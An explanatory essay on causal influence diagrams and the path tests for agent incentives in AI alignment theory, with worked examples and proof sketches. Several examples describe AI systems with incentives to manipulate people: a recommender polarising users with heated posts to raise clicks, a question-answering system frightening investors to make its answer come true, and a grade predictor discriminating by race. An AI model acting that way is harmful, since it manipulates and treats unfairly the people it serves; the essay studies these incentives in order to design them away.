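# Why graphical incentive criteria are easier to learn than other alignment theory toolkits

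## Diagrams of an agent's decision, and what "easy to learn" means

Causal incentive analysis is a branch of AI alignment theory, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Researchers draw an AI system's situation as a graph of causes and effects, marking what the system chooses and what it is meant to maximise. They call this graph a causal influence diagram (CID) and use it to ask what an ideal maximiser in the system's position would have reason to find out, react to or influence.

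Graphical incentive criteria draw on influence diagrams, which decision analysts developed in the 1970s to help people make better choices, and on the mathematics of causal graphs, much of which the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out later. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the diagrams to predict what a machine learning system trained on a given objective will do, rather than to help someone make a choice. One of its examples is a recommender system whose task is to earn clicks. Its designers would like to know whether it also has an incentive to change its users' opinions.

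### A diagram with three nodes

Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality*, an introductory post on the Alignment Forum, use an example small enough to keep in one's head. Mr Jones wants green grass and owns a sprinkler. The diagram has one node of each kind:

- Rain is a *chance node*, an event that nobody in the diagram chooses.
- The sprinkler is a *decision node*, which Mr Jones sets.
- The greenness of the grass is a *utility node*, a number that he tries to make as large as possible.

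Arrows run from rain to grass and from sprinkler to grass. An arrow means that changing the first thing would change the second, at least for some setting of everything else. Turning on the sprinkler today affects the grass tomorrow, but no arrow runs from grass to sprinkler because making the grass green tomorrow would not change the sprinkler today. Arrows may never form a loop.

A third arrow runs from rain to the sprinkler. It is an *information link* because it ends in a decision, and it means that Mr Jones sees whether it is raining before he decides.

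A *policy* is a rule that fixes the decision for every possible observation. With two kinds of weather and two settings of the tap, Mr Jones has four policies (more if he can choose at random). The *expected utility* of a policy is the average utility it yields, weighted by probability, and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy has higher expected utility.

Ranking the four requires numbers. Hammond and colleagues put the chance of rain at 30% and suppose that the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Scoring green grass as 1 and brown grass as 0 gives the middle column below. The right-hand column uses the same assumptions, except that the soil drains badly, so rain and the sprinkler together drown the grass.

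| Policy | Expected utility, normal soil | Expected utility, badly drained soil |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Always off | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| On only when dry | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| On only in rain | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Both columns have the same diagram. On normal soil, two policies tie for best and one of them ignores the weather, so seeing the rain is worth nothing to Mr Jones. On badly drained soil, the only optimal policy depends on the weather, and without the information link he could do no better than 0.7.

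### The diagram and the full model

That gap between the drawing and the numbers matters for everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues call the version with numbers a *structural causal influence model*, and define it as a package of four things:

- the diagram itself, in which every node has finitely many possible values and the utilities are real numbers;
- one background variable per node, standing for whatever the diagram leaves out;
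- a function for each node except the decision, which computes the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its background variable;
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

The decision node has no function until the agent supplies one, called the policy. Once the policy is chosen, the probability of every outcome is fixed. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum.

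Whether an agent has an incentive depends on the full model. The diagram alone shows only whether *some* model with those arrows produces the incentive, in which case the diagram *admits* it. Mr Jones's diagram admits an incentive to respond to rain because the badly drained lawn produces one, even though the normal lawn does not. Showing that a diagram does not admit an incentive is a much stronger result, because then no choice of soil, weather or anything else that fits the arrows will create it.

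The 2021 results cover diagrams with a single decision. Everitt and colleagues consider such diagrams adequate for supervised learning, bandit problems (choosing among options with uncertain payoffs) and the one-off choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

### Influence, information and blocked paths

A *directed path* through such a diagram follows the arrows forward at every step. Two directed paths lead from rain to the grass, one direct and one through Mr Jones's decision. Influence can travel only along directed paths, so if none leads from one node to another, interfering with the first cannot change the second in any model.

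Information, however, can also travel against the arrows. Wet shoes are evidence of rain, even though they don't cause it. *D-separation* is the rule for determining whether two variables must be independent once certain others are known. To apply it, we trace a path between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and then look at each run of three neighbouring nodes. Each run fits one of three patterns.

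**Chain.** A burglar sets off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. The call is evidence of a burglar. Knowing the middle of a chain blocks it, so someone who can already hear the alarm learns nothing more about burglars from the call.

In a **fork**, one variable affects two others. For example, exercise raises a step count and dirties gym clothes, so dirty clothes suggest a high step count even though neither causes the other. If you already know how much exercise took place, you learn nothing more about the step count from the clothes. Knowing the middle variable blocks a fork too.

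**Collider.** A burglar can set off the alarm, and so can a small earthquake. The rule is reversed here, so the path is blocked when the alarm's state is unknown, and knowing whether it rang opens the path. Burglars and earthquakes are independent until then. If each has a one in a hundred chance of occurring on a given night, and the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them occurs, then the probability of a burglar rises to just over 50% when it rings. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability returns to 1%, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Knowing about anything downstream of the alarm, such as a call from the security company, also opens the path.

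A path carries information only if every set of three consecutive nodes along it is open. Two nodes are *d-separated* given what is known when every path between them is blocked.

Two theorems from around 1990, recounted in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), justify using a diagram to answer questions about probabilities. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved that d-separated variables are independent whatever probabilities the diagram is given. Dan Geiger and Pearl, and later Christopher Meek, proved the converse, that if two variables are not d-separated, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent. So the rule never wrongly guarantees independence, and no other rule based only on the arrows could correctly guarantee more. A learner can use the rule without having seen either proof.

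### The claim, and who has made it

The claim under test has two parts. The first is that people can use the results of incentive analysis by reading paths in a diagram, without research-level mathematics. The second is that this makes the results easier to learn than the other theoretical toolkits in alignment.

The framework's own literature gives good support for the first part. In 2019, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues set out to provide "a simple and systematic method for inferring agent incentives", with answers that come "directly from the graph". They put the proofs in an appendix and wrote separate, "gentler" sections on how to use and interpret each test. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew the leading proposals for safe advanced AI in this notation in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, and hoped the drawings would be "an accessible and visual introduction"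 to them.

Later introductions were written for an even wider audience. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues promised to limit jargon so that the series would be "accessible to researchers from a range of backgrounds". The next post in the series, the one with Mr Jones, assumes basic "familiarity with (conditional) probabilities".

These are statements of intent by people who want others to adopt their framework, so they are limited evidence. A table in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) is better evidence. It lists the formal definition of each incentive next to its path test. One definition involves comparing conditional expectations, under every optimal policy, between the actual world and a hypothetical one in which the decision acts through only a single variable. The matching test is whether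 a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. Someone who could not understand the definition could still apply the test.

The comparative part has much weaker backing. None of the statements above sets the diagrams against another toolkit or claims that they are easier than one. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues do mention agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, but as one of several research directions that they hope to complement. The comparison has to be made from scratch, and it involves three other toolkits:

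- *Logic-based agent foundations* uses mathematical logic, especially the theory of what formal systems can prove about themselves, to study how an ideal agent could reason about itself and about other agents.
- *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision in which the agent holds sets of probability distributions instead of a single one and prepares for the worst case among them.
- *Singular learning theory* applies algebraic geometry to statistical models, neural networks among them, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

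These toolkits were built to answer different questions, so ease of learning is no guide to which one is worth learning.

### Three tasks and the evidence for each

"Easy to learn" is ambiguous in a way that could settle the whole comparison by accident. Reading a bus timetable is easy and designing one is not, and it would be unfair to compare the passengers of one city with the planners of another. So the comparison uses the same three tasks for every toolkit:

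- **Applying**: using a known result on a model that someone else has already set up.
- **Modelling**: setting up a model of a new case.
- **Proving**: establishing a new result.

The obvious evidence for how easily people learn to apply the criteria is what teachers require and how long they take. The stated requirement is conditional probability, though in practice learners also need expected values and some patience with sums and products. Class Central's catalogue entry for the *UAI 2023 Tutorial* lists a session by James Fox and Tom Everitt that lasts 1 hour 36 minutes. Incentives take up only part of it, since the slides, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), place them among more than a dozen other concepts, from blame to deception. However, a listener may need longer than the session to start getting the answers right. Software makes the criteria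 easier still to apply. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python package that solves and analyses these diagrams, so users can check answers they have worked out by hand.

Giving fifty newcomers the rules and twenty diagrams and counting their wrong verdicts would provide better evidence than any of this, but no such experiment on the incentive criteria seems to exist. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) surveys the nearest research, on how people reason within a known causal structure, how they estimate its parameters and how they learn the structure itself. The first question is close to applying the criteria and the last is close to modelling a decision, but reasoning about causes in general is a different skill from checking a path rule on paper.

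In such an experiment, colliders would be the place to look for mistakes, because their rule is the reverse of the rule for the other two patterns. Even specialists can word it loosely. Under the 2019 definition by Everitt and colleagues, a collider is open when one of its descendants is known, which, read literally, omits the case where the collider itself is known. The omission does no harm in their theorem, where every observation has the decision as a descendant and the test treats the decision as known, but a beginner who copied the definition into another setting could get a wrong answer.

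Mathematical prerequisites are weak evidence of how hard modelling is, because the hard part may be knowing the system. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) suggests that one reason only a handful of later works have used incentive concepts in practical experiments may be that evaluators need to know enough about a system to apply the criteria. The most informative test would be to give two competent people the same system and see whether they draw the same arrows and, where they differ, whether the verdict changes.

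One can judge how hard proving is to learn from the length of existing proofs, the theory they draw on and the problems that remain open. Length is a useful warning, but it can mislead on its own because a one-page proof may rest on a year of coursework. In Carey's thesis, the supplementary material for a single partial result on diagrams with several decisions takes up seventeen pages, and the complete criterion for those diagrams was still an open problem when he submitted the thesis.

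## How incentives are read off a diagram

Two of the four incentives in the 2021 framework, value of information and value of control, measure how much an ability would help the agent, even if the agent lacks it. The other two, response incentives and instrumental control incentives, depend on the abilities the agent has. A pilot whose altimeter is broken beyond repair would still fly better knowing the altitude, so altitude has value of information, but there is no response incentive because the pilot has no reading to respond to. Likewise, a chess program would gain from making its opponent resign at once, so the resignation has value of control, but there is no instrumental control incentive because no move can force it. Carey and colleagues used cases like these to argue that value of information and value of control, the older notions, overstate the incentives that shape behaviour.

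### Four definitions and four tests

A variable X that the decision does not affect has **value of information** if the agent's best achievable expected utility is higher when it observes X before deciding than when it does not. For Mr Jones on badly drained soil, seeing the rain raises the best expected utility from 0.7 to 1.0, so its value is 0.3.

To test whether a diagram admits value of information for X, you first draw an arrow from X to the decision if there isn't one already. Then you treat the decision and all the other observations as known, and look for an open path between X and a utility node downstream of the decision. The diagram admits value of information for X exactly when there is such a path. X can't be downstream of the decision, because the new arrow would close a loop.

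An observation that passes this test is *requisite*. If you cut the information links from all the observations that fail, you get the *minimal reduction* of the diagram, which is used in two of the other tests. The order of the cuts doesn't affect the result.

A policy responds to X if forcing X to some value would change the decision, for at least one setting of the background variables. X has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds to it. On normal soil, one of Mr Jones's two best policies ignores the rain, so rain has no response incentive.

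The test is to form the minimal reduction and look for a directed path from X to the decision, because a change in X has to reach the decision through an observation worth using. Carey and colleagues gave the same test as a checklist that needs no reduced diagram: X has a directed path to some observation, the decision has a directed path to a utility, and that observation is d-connected to that utility given the decision and the other observations. Some beginners may prefer the checklist.

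A variable X has **value of control** if the agent can reach a higher expected utility by choosing both its own policy and the rule that produces X than by choosing its policy alone. The new rule may use only X's parents and X's own background variable. Everitt and colleagues quoted an older formulation in 2019, in which value of control is the most a decision maker should pay a wizard to control the variable.

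There is an incentive to intervene on X if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility. The path may run through the decision. For example, the 2019 paper describes a system that reads a step count from a fitness tracker and recommends how many calories to eat. Better tracker firmware doesn't directly make anyone fitter, but it makes the step count more accurate, which improves the recommendation. The system also receives an estimate of walking distance, calculated from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information, so the reduction removes its link to the decision, and improving the estimate has no value.

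The **instrumental control incentive** has the hardest definition of the four, which is explained at the end of this section. Roughly, there is such an incentive on X if the agent's decision can change its utility through X. The test is the easiest of the four because it only checks whether the original diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility.

| Incentive on X | Test | What the reader uses |
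|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Add a link from X to the decision, then look for an open path from X to a downstream utility | The three d-separation patterns |
| Response incentive | Directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction | The same patterns, once per observation, then following arrows |
| Value of control | Directed path from X to a utility in the minimal reduction | The same patterns, once per observation, then following arrows |
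| Instrumental control incentive | Directed path from the decision through X to a utility | Following arrows |

Nothing in the right-hand column involves a probability or an optimal policy, although all four definitions do.

### Predicting grades

In the main fairness example from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a model to predict the grades of applicants. The model's utility is its accuracy. It sees each applicant's gender and high school, and the university does not want it to treat people differently because of their gender or race. The diagram has seven arrows:

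- race → high school
- high school → education
- education → grade
- grade → accuracy
- high school → prediction
- gender → prediction
- prediction → accuracy

The missing arrows are assumptions too. In this imaginary cohort, gender affects neither the choice of school nor the grade, and race affects the grade only through the school.

For gender, one of the two observations, the known variables are the prediction and the high school. Two paths lead from gender to accuracy. The short one is gender → prediction → accuracy. The prediction is the middle of a chain and is known, so it blocks this path. The long one is gender → prediction ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. Here the prediction is a collider, so knowing it opens the path at that point. But the next node, high school, is the middle of a fork and is also known, so it blocks the path. Since both paths are blocked, gender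 is not requisite.

For high school, the known variables are the prediction and gender. The path high school → education → grade → accuracy is a chain, and neither education nor grade is known, so the path is open and high school is requisite.

The minimal reduction therefore omits only the arrow from gender to the prediction. The path race → high school → prediction remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race and on high school, but not on gender.

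Under a definition that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a decision is *counterfactually fair* if changing a person's sensitive attribute, and everything that change would affect, would not alter the decision. Everitt and colleagues proved that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it. Kusner's graph test is broader and flags any attribute with a directed path to the decision. Here it flags both race and gender, because a badly trained model could discriminate on either. The response incentive test flags only race, because pursuing accuracy can itself push the model to discriminate on it.

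To check whether giving the model an applicant's race would improve its accuracy, we add an arrow from race to the prediction and treat the prediction, gender and high school as known. The known school or the known prediction then blocks every path from race to accuracy. The school already provides any useful information that race could, so race has no value of information, even though it can have a response incentive.

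The same tests on every node give the following verdicts, where "yes" means that the diagram admits the incentive.

| Node | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |
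| Accuracy | not applicable | not applicable | yes | yes |

A model that could set students' grades could predict them very easily, so grades have value of control. But no arrow leads from the prediction to the grade, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

To remove the response incentive on race, Everitt and colleagues take away the model's access to the high school variable. The only arrow left into the prediction comes from gender, and that arrow fails the requisite test as before. The reduction cuts it, so nothing leads to the prediction and no variable can have a response incentive.

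The school is no longer among the known variables, so the path race → high school → education → grade → accuracy is open, and the diagram now admits value of information for race. Both results for race have therefore reversed. The redesigned model has no incentive to discriminate given what it observes, but it might use race if that information became available. The paper points out that this could happen through an unforeseen correlation between race and something the model does observe, perhaps a postcode field added to the application form.

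The repair also leaves the model in this diagram with no useful information, so the model can do no better than predict the same grade for every applicant. The fairness verdict doesn't reflect this loss. A real application form has more fields, and each would need its own node and test.

Changing the objective can change the result as much as changing the inputs can. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues applied the value of information test to a well-known admissions case at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. They drew diagrams for two imaginary universities that both admit students based on department choice, so the causal path from gender to admission is the same. One university uses department choice to fill each department with the right number of students, and its diagram admits no value of information for gender.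 The other uses it as a proxy for gender, to skew the student body covertly, and its diagram does admit value of information for gender. An outsider may be unable to tell which objective a university has, but the developers of a machine learning system know its objective because they chose it.

### Recommending posts

The recommender's diagram has six arrows. A user's original opinions affect the system's model of those opinions, and the system chooses posts based only on that model. The posts and the original opinions together produce the user's *influenced* opinions. Clicks, which are the utility, depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

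The only observation is the model of opinions, and it is requisite because an open path connects it to clicks when the posts are known. The path runs from the model back to original opinions, then forward through influenced opinions to clicks, and it is open because nothing on it is known. The minimal reduction is therefore the same as the original diagram.

Every node except the decision has a directed path to clicks, so the diagram admits value of control for all of them. This includes original opinions, since the recommender might earn more clicks from people who had arrived with other views. But no arrow leads from the posts to the original opinions, so they have no instrumental control incentive. Influenced opinions have both value of control and an instrumental control incentive, because they lie on the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. As an example of this incentive, Everitt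 and colleagues suggest that a recommender could raise its click rate by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on.

Their redesign rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. Arrows run to predicted clicks from the posts and from the model of opinions, but not from influenced opinions. This removes the path through influenced opinions, and with it the instrumental control incentive on them. The incentive on predicted clicks remains, so the system still has a reason to pick posts that the user would like.

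However, the redesigned diagram still has the arrow from posts to influenced opinions. The posts still change people's minds, and the redesign removes only the reward for doing so. The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects, so a system with no such incentive on opinions could still polarise its users by accident.

The redesign also depends on how the designers train the click predictor. Everitt and colleagues warn that it must predict what the original user would click, before any posts changed that user's opinions. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own.

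Under the value of information test, the recommender in the original diagram could gain from knowing a user's true opinions, because they affect clicks through the influenced opinions. In the redesigned diagram, the known model of opinions blocks every path from the true opinions to the reward, so the recommender also loses any incentive to discover errors in that model.

An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the decision to X and another from X to a utility, so designers can remove the incentive by cutting either one. A proposal by Stuart Armstrong, which Everitt and colleagues drew as diagrams in 2019, alternates between the two cuts for a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct answers. A respected system that is asked whether a company will go bankrupt might make its own answer come true by frightening investors. The path is answer → world → reward.

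Armstrong's solution to self-fulfilling prophecies is to toss a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of zero whatever happens, which cuts the path between the world and the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, which cuts the path between the answer and the world, and a machine later sets the reward by checking the answer against the truth. Either way, the system cannot gain reward by making its own answer come true, and a reader can see this at a glance in each diagram.

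### Leaving the work to a computer

Tracing every path by hand works for seven arrows but soon becomes impractical as diagrams grow. Suppose a diagram splits into two routes that rejoin, twenty times in a row. It has only 80 arrows, but more than a million paths run from one end to the other.

An algorithm called Bayes-ball gets round this by never listing the paths. Ross Shachter published it as a conference paper in 1998 and it went online fifteen years later, so the citation reads Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*. The algorithm sends an imaginary ball around the graph, starting from the variable of interest, and a few rules decide where it goes next:

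- At an unobserved node, a ball arriving from a parent passes on to all the children.
- At an unobserved node, a ball arriving from a child goes on to all the parents and also bounces back to all the children.
- At an observed node, a ball arriving from a parent bounces back to all the parents.
- At an observed node, a ball arriving from a child stops.

The ball's moves correspond to the three d-separation patterns. Passing straight through an unobserved node is an open chain, bouncing from child to child is an open fork, and bouncing from parent to parent is an open collider. If an unobserved collider has an observed descendant, the ball rolls down to the descendant and bounces back up.

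The ball never needs to cross an arrow twice in the same direction, because a second crossing would reach nothing new. In the diagram with a million paths, 160 crossings are enough. Shachter proved that the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows.

To find requisite observations, the ball starts at the utilities downstream of the decision and moves through the diagram without using the information links. The decision and its observations count as observed. Any observation the ball reaches is requisite. In the grade example, the ball goes from accuracy to the prediction, which is observed, and stops there. It also travels back through grade and education to high school and stops there. It never reaches gender, so a single run shows that high school is requisite and gender is not.

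In 2019, Everitt and colleagues adapted the procedure for use with a pencil. The reader marks the decision and the observations, then bounces forward off unmarked nodes and backward off marked ones. They note that Bayes-ball sometimes fails to detect useless observations, and recommend repeatedly cutting links with the d-separation test instead. This should not matter with a single decision because, by Shachter's theorem, the ball reaches an observation exactly when it is requisite under the d-separation test.

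Software already does these jobs. aGrUM's *bayesBall.h File Reference* documents a version of the algorithm in a C++ library for graphical models, including a function that returns the requisite nodes. *PyCID* provides a function for each of the four incentive tests. The user lists the arrows and specifies which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. Probabilities are optional, but if the user supplies them, the package can also calculate how much an observation is worth.

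The package has been run on both examples above. For the grade diagram, it lists high school, education and grade as admitting value of information. One line of code deletes the link from high school to the prediction, and the package then finds no response incentives.

For the recommender, the software's list of instrumental control incentives includes the posts themselves, which the 2021 paper leaves out when it discusses the example. The extra entry is harmless. The paper's notation allows a directed path to have length zero, so the posts, which are the decision, technically lie on a path from themselves to clicks. Still, a student checking homework against the software would find one more answer than expected.

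### The definition behind the shortest test

A reader can test for an instrumental control incentive by following the arrows in the diagram, although its definition requires a *nested counterfactual*, one hypothetical situation inside another.

Carey and colleagues introduce nested counterfactuals with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. This decision could affect test results in several ways, including by changing attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, they consider a lecture held in person, with only attendance changed to what it would have been online. The test results in this hypothetical case are a nested counterfactual.

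For the general definition, write X(d) for the value that X would take if the decision were d, and U(X(d)) for the total utility if X took that value while the decision itself stayed as the policy sets it. Given some particular set of observations, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X(d)) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

E stands for expected value. The formula in the 2021 paper does not specify which d is meant, but the 2020 version does, and it requires only one alternative decision that makes a difference.

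Some invented numbers show what the calculation involves. Suppose that every user of the recommender starts out moderate. Calm posts leave them moderate and heated posts polarise them. Clicks per hundred posts are as follows:

| | Calm posts | Heated posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate user | 40 | 30 |
| Polarised user | 20 | 70 |

Calm posts leave the user moderate and earn 40 clicks. Heated posts polarise the user and earn 70, so the optimal policy shows heated posts. To test for an incentive on influenced opinions, we keep the heated posts but give the user the opinions that calm posts would have left. A moderate user shown heated posts clicks only 30 times. Since 30 differs from 70, the incentive is present. The change of opinion is the only reason to show heated posts here, because if the user stayed moderate, calm posts would earn more clicks, 40 compared with 30.

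Under these assumptions, the situation that yields 30 clicks never occurs, because anyone who has seen the heated posts is already polarised. The designers therefore could not find that number by watching the recommender. They would need to know the function that generates clicks.

This example has one optimal policy and no randomness. In general, a person applying the definition has to find every optimal policy. For each one, they have to work out X under the alternative decision, put that value back into the original situation with all the background variables unchanged, and then average over the background variables.

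The order of the words in the definition affects what it requires. In Carey and colleagues' definition, the set of observations for which the two sides differ can vary between optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues require the two sides to differ for the same set of observations under every optimal policy, which is a stricter condition on a model. Both papers prove the same path test for their definition, so someone who only wants to know whether a diagram admits the incentive can trace posts → influenced opinions → clicks without knowing which definition is in use.

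## What the proofs behind the criteria require

Trusting a path test means trusting two theorems, one for soundness and one for completeness. A test is *sound* if it never rules out an incentive that some model with the diagram's arrows could produce. It is *complete* if it rules out every incentive that no such model could produce. A soundness proof has to cover all possible models. A completeness proof has to supply a model that produces the incentive for every diagram that passes the test, however complicated, and most of the difficulty is in constructing these models.

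### Ruling an incentive out

The shortest soundness proof is the one for instrumental control incentives. It relies on the rule that influence travels only along directed paths.

We can see why the rule holds by forcing the decision to a new value and going through the nodes in an order where parents always come before their children. If no directed path leads from the decision to a node, none leads to that node's parents either, so the parents keep their old values. The background variable does too, so the node's function returns the same value as before.

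If a diagram has no directed path from the decision through X to a utility, then either the decision has no path to X or X has no path to a utility. In the first case, X would take the same value under any other decision. In the second, the value of X makes no difference to utility. Either way, the two sides of the definition are equal for every setting of the background variables, so their averages are equal too and there is no incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this in one paragraph.

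The proofs for the other three tests also use the fact that some optimal policy ignores every non-requisite observation. To show this, the proof starts with any optimal policy and changes it so that the agent always acts as if the non-requisite observations had taken one fixed set of values. Given the decision and the other observations, the non-requisite ones carry no information about utility, so this change does not lower expected utility.

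This argument is easy to get wrong because the requisite test checks observations one at a time, with all the others known, while the altered policy ignores all the useless ones together. If two thermometers always agree, either one is useless to someone who can read the other, but someone who throws away both no longer knows the temperature.

The trap does no harm here because d-separation never classifies both thermometers as useless. If the temperature affects both thermometers and utility, the path from each thermometer through the temperature to utility is open, whatever the other thermometer shows. More generally, an open path from a utility to a group of observations reaches one of them first, and that observation would have passed the requisite test by itself.

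If no directed path leads from X to the decision in the minimal reduction, an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations does not respond to X. A response incentive on X requires every optimal policy to respond to X, so this policy rules one out.

In the proof for value of control, the agent chooses the rule for X as well as its own policy. It still has a best policy that uses only requisite observations. If X has no path to a utility in the minimal reduction, then under that policy the new rule for X does not change the agent's expected utility, so the agent could have done as well with the original rule.

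To check every line, a reader would also need some of the *do-calculus*, Pearl's rules for reasoning about interventions, which the paper cites without proof.

### When dependence is worth nothing

Completeness is also easiest to prove for instrumental control incentives, so they have the shortest proofs despite having the hardest definition. Given a directed path from the decision through X to a utility, let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later node on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to zero. The only optimal policy chooses 1 and earns 1. If X had taken the value it takes when the decision is 0, utility would have been 0, so the incentive is present.

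Proving that X can have value of information requires more than the converse theorem of Geiger, Pearl and Meek. By that theorem, if X is not d-separated from utility, some choice of probabilities makes the two dependent. Seeing X would then tell the agent something about its utility, but this does not show that seeing X is worth anything.

On normal soil, Mr Jones's grass depends entirely on the rain when the sprinkler is off. But no policy is better than always running the sprinkler, so seeing the rain is worth nothing to him.

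Another example is a gambler who may accept or decline a fair bet, and who can first look at a card showing whether the stake is $1 or $100. If the gambler accepts, the winnings vary more widely at the higher stake, but their average is zero at either stake, so the card is worthless to someone who cares only about the average.

Both diagrams admit value of information, as the badly drained soil showed in Mr Jones's case. But d-separation does not supply the numbers that make the information valuable, so whoever proves the criterion has to find them for every diagram with an open path.

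### A coin and a scrambled bit

The smallest example comes from *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022). An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then makes a decision. Its utility is 1 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Because the agent sees the coin, it can always match it, so its expected utility is 1. If it couldn't see the coin, it would be right half the time whatever it did, and its expected utility would be 0.5. The observation is therefore worth 0.5.

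The same idea works for any open path without colliders. The prover puts the coin at the path's fork, or at its start if it has no fork, and has every other node on the path copy the result.

Colliders need a different trick. Suppose the path is Z → W ← Q → utility, and the agent sees Z and W but not Q. Let Z and Q be independent fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. Let W be their *exclusive-or*, which is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ. The utility is 1 if the decision equals Q.

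| Z | Q (hidden) | W | Exclusive-or of Z and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column matches the column for Q, so an agent that sees both Z and W can work out Q and earn 1 every time.

If the agent sees that W is 0 but doesn't see Z, two equally likely rows of the table fit, with different values of Q. The same is true when W is 1, so the agent is down to 0.5. It does no better with Z alone, because Z is independent of Q.

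W is like a coded message, and Z is the key. Z is uninformative on its own and has no influence on the utility, but observing it raises expected utility by 0.5 for an agent that also observes W. An open collider path can make a variable worth observing in this way.

If a path contains several colliders, the prover gives each fork its own random bit and sets each collider to the exclusive-or of its two neighbours on the path. The agent then takes the exclusive-or of Z and all the collider values. Every bit except the last appears twice and cancels, and the utility depends on whether the decision equals that last bit.

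Everitt and colleagues use the signs +1 and −1, multiplied together, instead of bits. This allows a third value, 0. The signal is multiplied by X on its way to the agent. X normally equals 1, but forcing it to 0 erases the signal, and decisions made without the signal earn 0 on average instead of 1. So every optimal policy has to respond to X.

One construction thus gives completeness for both response incentives and value of information. It also covers the harder case of value of control, in which the path from X to utility passes through the decision, if the switch is initially off, because the agent would gain by turning it on.

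The idea fits in a four-row table, but the proof takes about two pages because parts of a diagram can overlap. The path that carries information may cross the path from the decision to the utility. Two colliders may reach the agent through the same node. Nodes with different roles in the construction may coincide. Everitt and colleagues reroute paths where they cross and handle the coincidences case by case. None of this requires advanced mathematics, but a learner would have to get used to reasoning about all possible diagrams at once, which is a different skill from tracing paths in one.

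### An argument with a gap in it

Even specialists have made mistakes in such proofs. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen published a completeness argument for value of information in 1999, and Everitt and colleagues later found two faults in it.

One problem is in the criterion itself, which counts X among the known variables when it tests X. Taken literally, this blocks every path from X. In the grade example, the criterion would then classify the high school as useless to the model, although it is the only useful observation.

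The other fault is in the reasoning. Nielsen and Jensen treated an observation as requisite once they had shown that utility depended on it, but this inference fails for Mr Jones and the gambler. Van Merwijk and colleagues consider this the more important fault. It is also harder to repair, because the repair requires a construction like the one with the scrambled bit.

Everitt and colleagues posted their result for single decisions as a preprint in 2019. Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim then found it independently and published in 2020, as did Sanghack Lee and Bareinboim.

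People could safely use the correct test despite this gap. Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon had shown in 1998 that it was sound, so any observation that failed it was useless. For about twenty years, it remained unknown whether a better test could rule out more observations.

### When somebody else can do the work

Many AI systems make a series of decisions. A diagram with several decision nodes has to show what the agent remembers, so an arrow runs from an earlier observation or decision to a later decision only if the agent still remembers it. A forgetful agent is mathematically the same as a team whose members share a single utility, and a team is easier to picture. We can use a team of two, Ann and Ben, in which Ann decides first.

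Most proved results about such diagrams concern *soluble* ones, in which each decision can be optimised without knowing the rules followed at earlier decisions. If Ben sees everything that Ann saw and did, the diagram is soluble, because knowing the rule she followed wouldn't help him choose. It can also be soluble if he missed some of this, as long as what he missed is irrelevant to his choice.

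Solubility also has a path test. Each decision gets an extra parent that represents the rule followed there. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that each decision and its observations d-separate the rules of all earlier decisions from the utilities downstream of that decision.

The reader still finds worthless observations in a soluble diagram by cutting links that fail the requisite test, but now one cut can make another link useless. Suppose that Ann reads a number and writes Ben a memo, and that Ben's score depends on the number and on his own answer. If Ben can read the number himself, he learns nothing new from the memo, so the reader cuts the link from the memo to his answer. Ann's memo then affects nothing, and she has no reason to read the number either, so the link from the number to her memo, which passed the test at first, now fails it. The reader repeats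 the test until no links fail, and the order of the cuts still makes no difference.

Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved it sound. Nobody proved it complete until 2022, partly because the coin construction doesn't work when there is a second decision.

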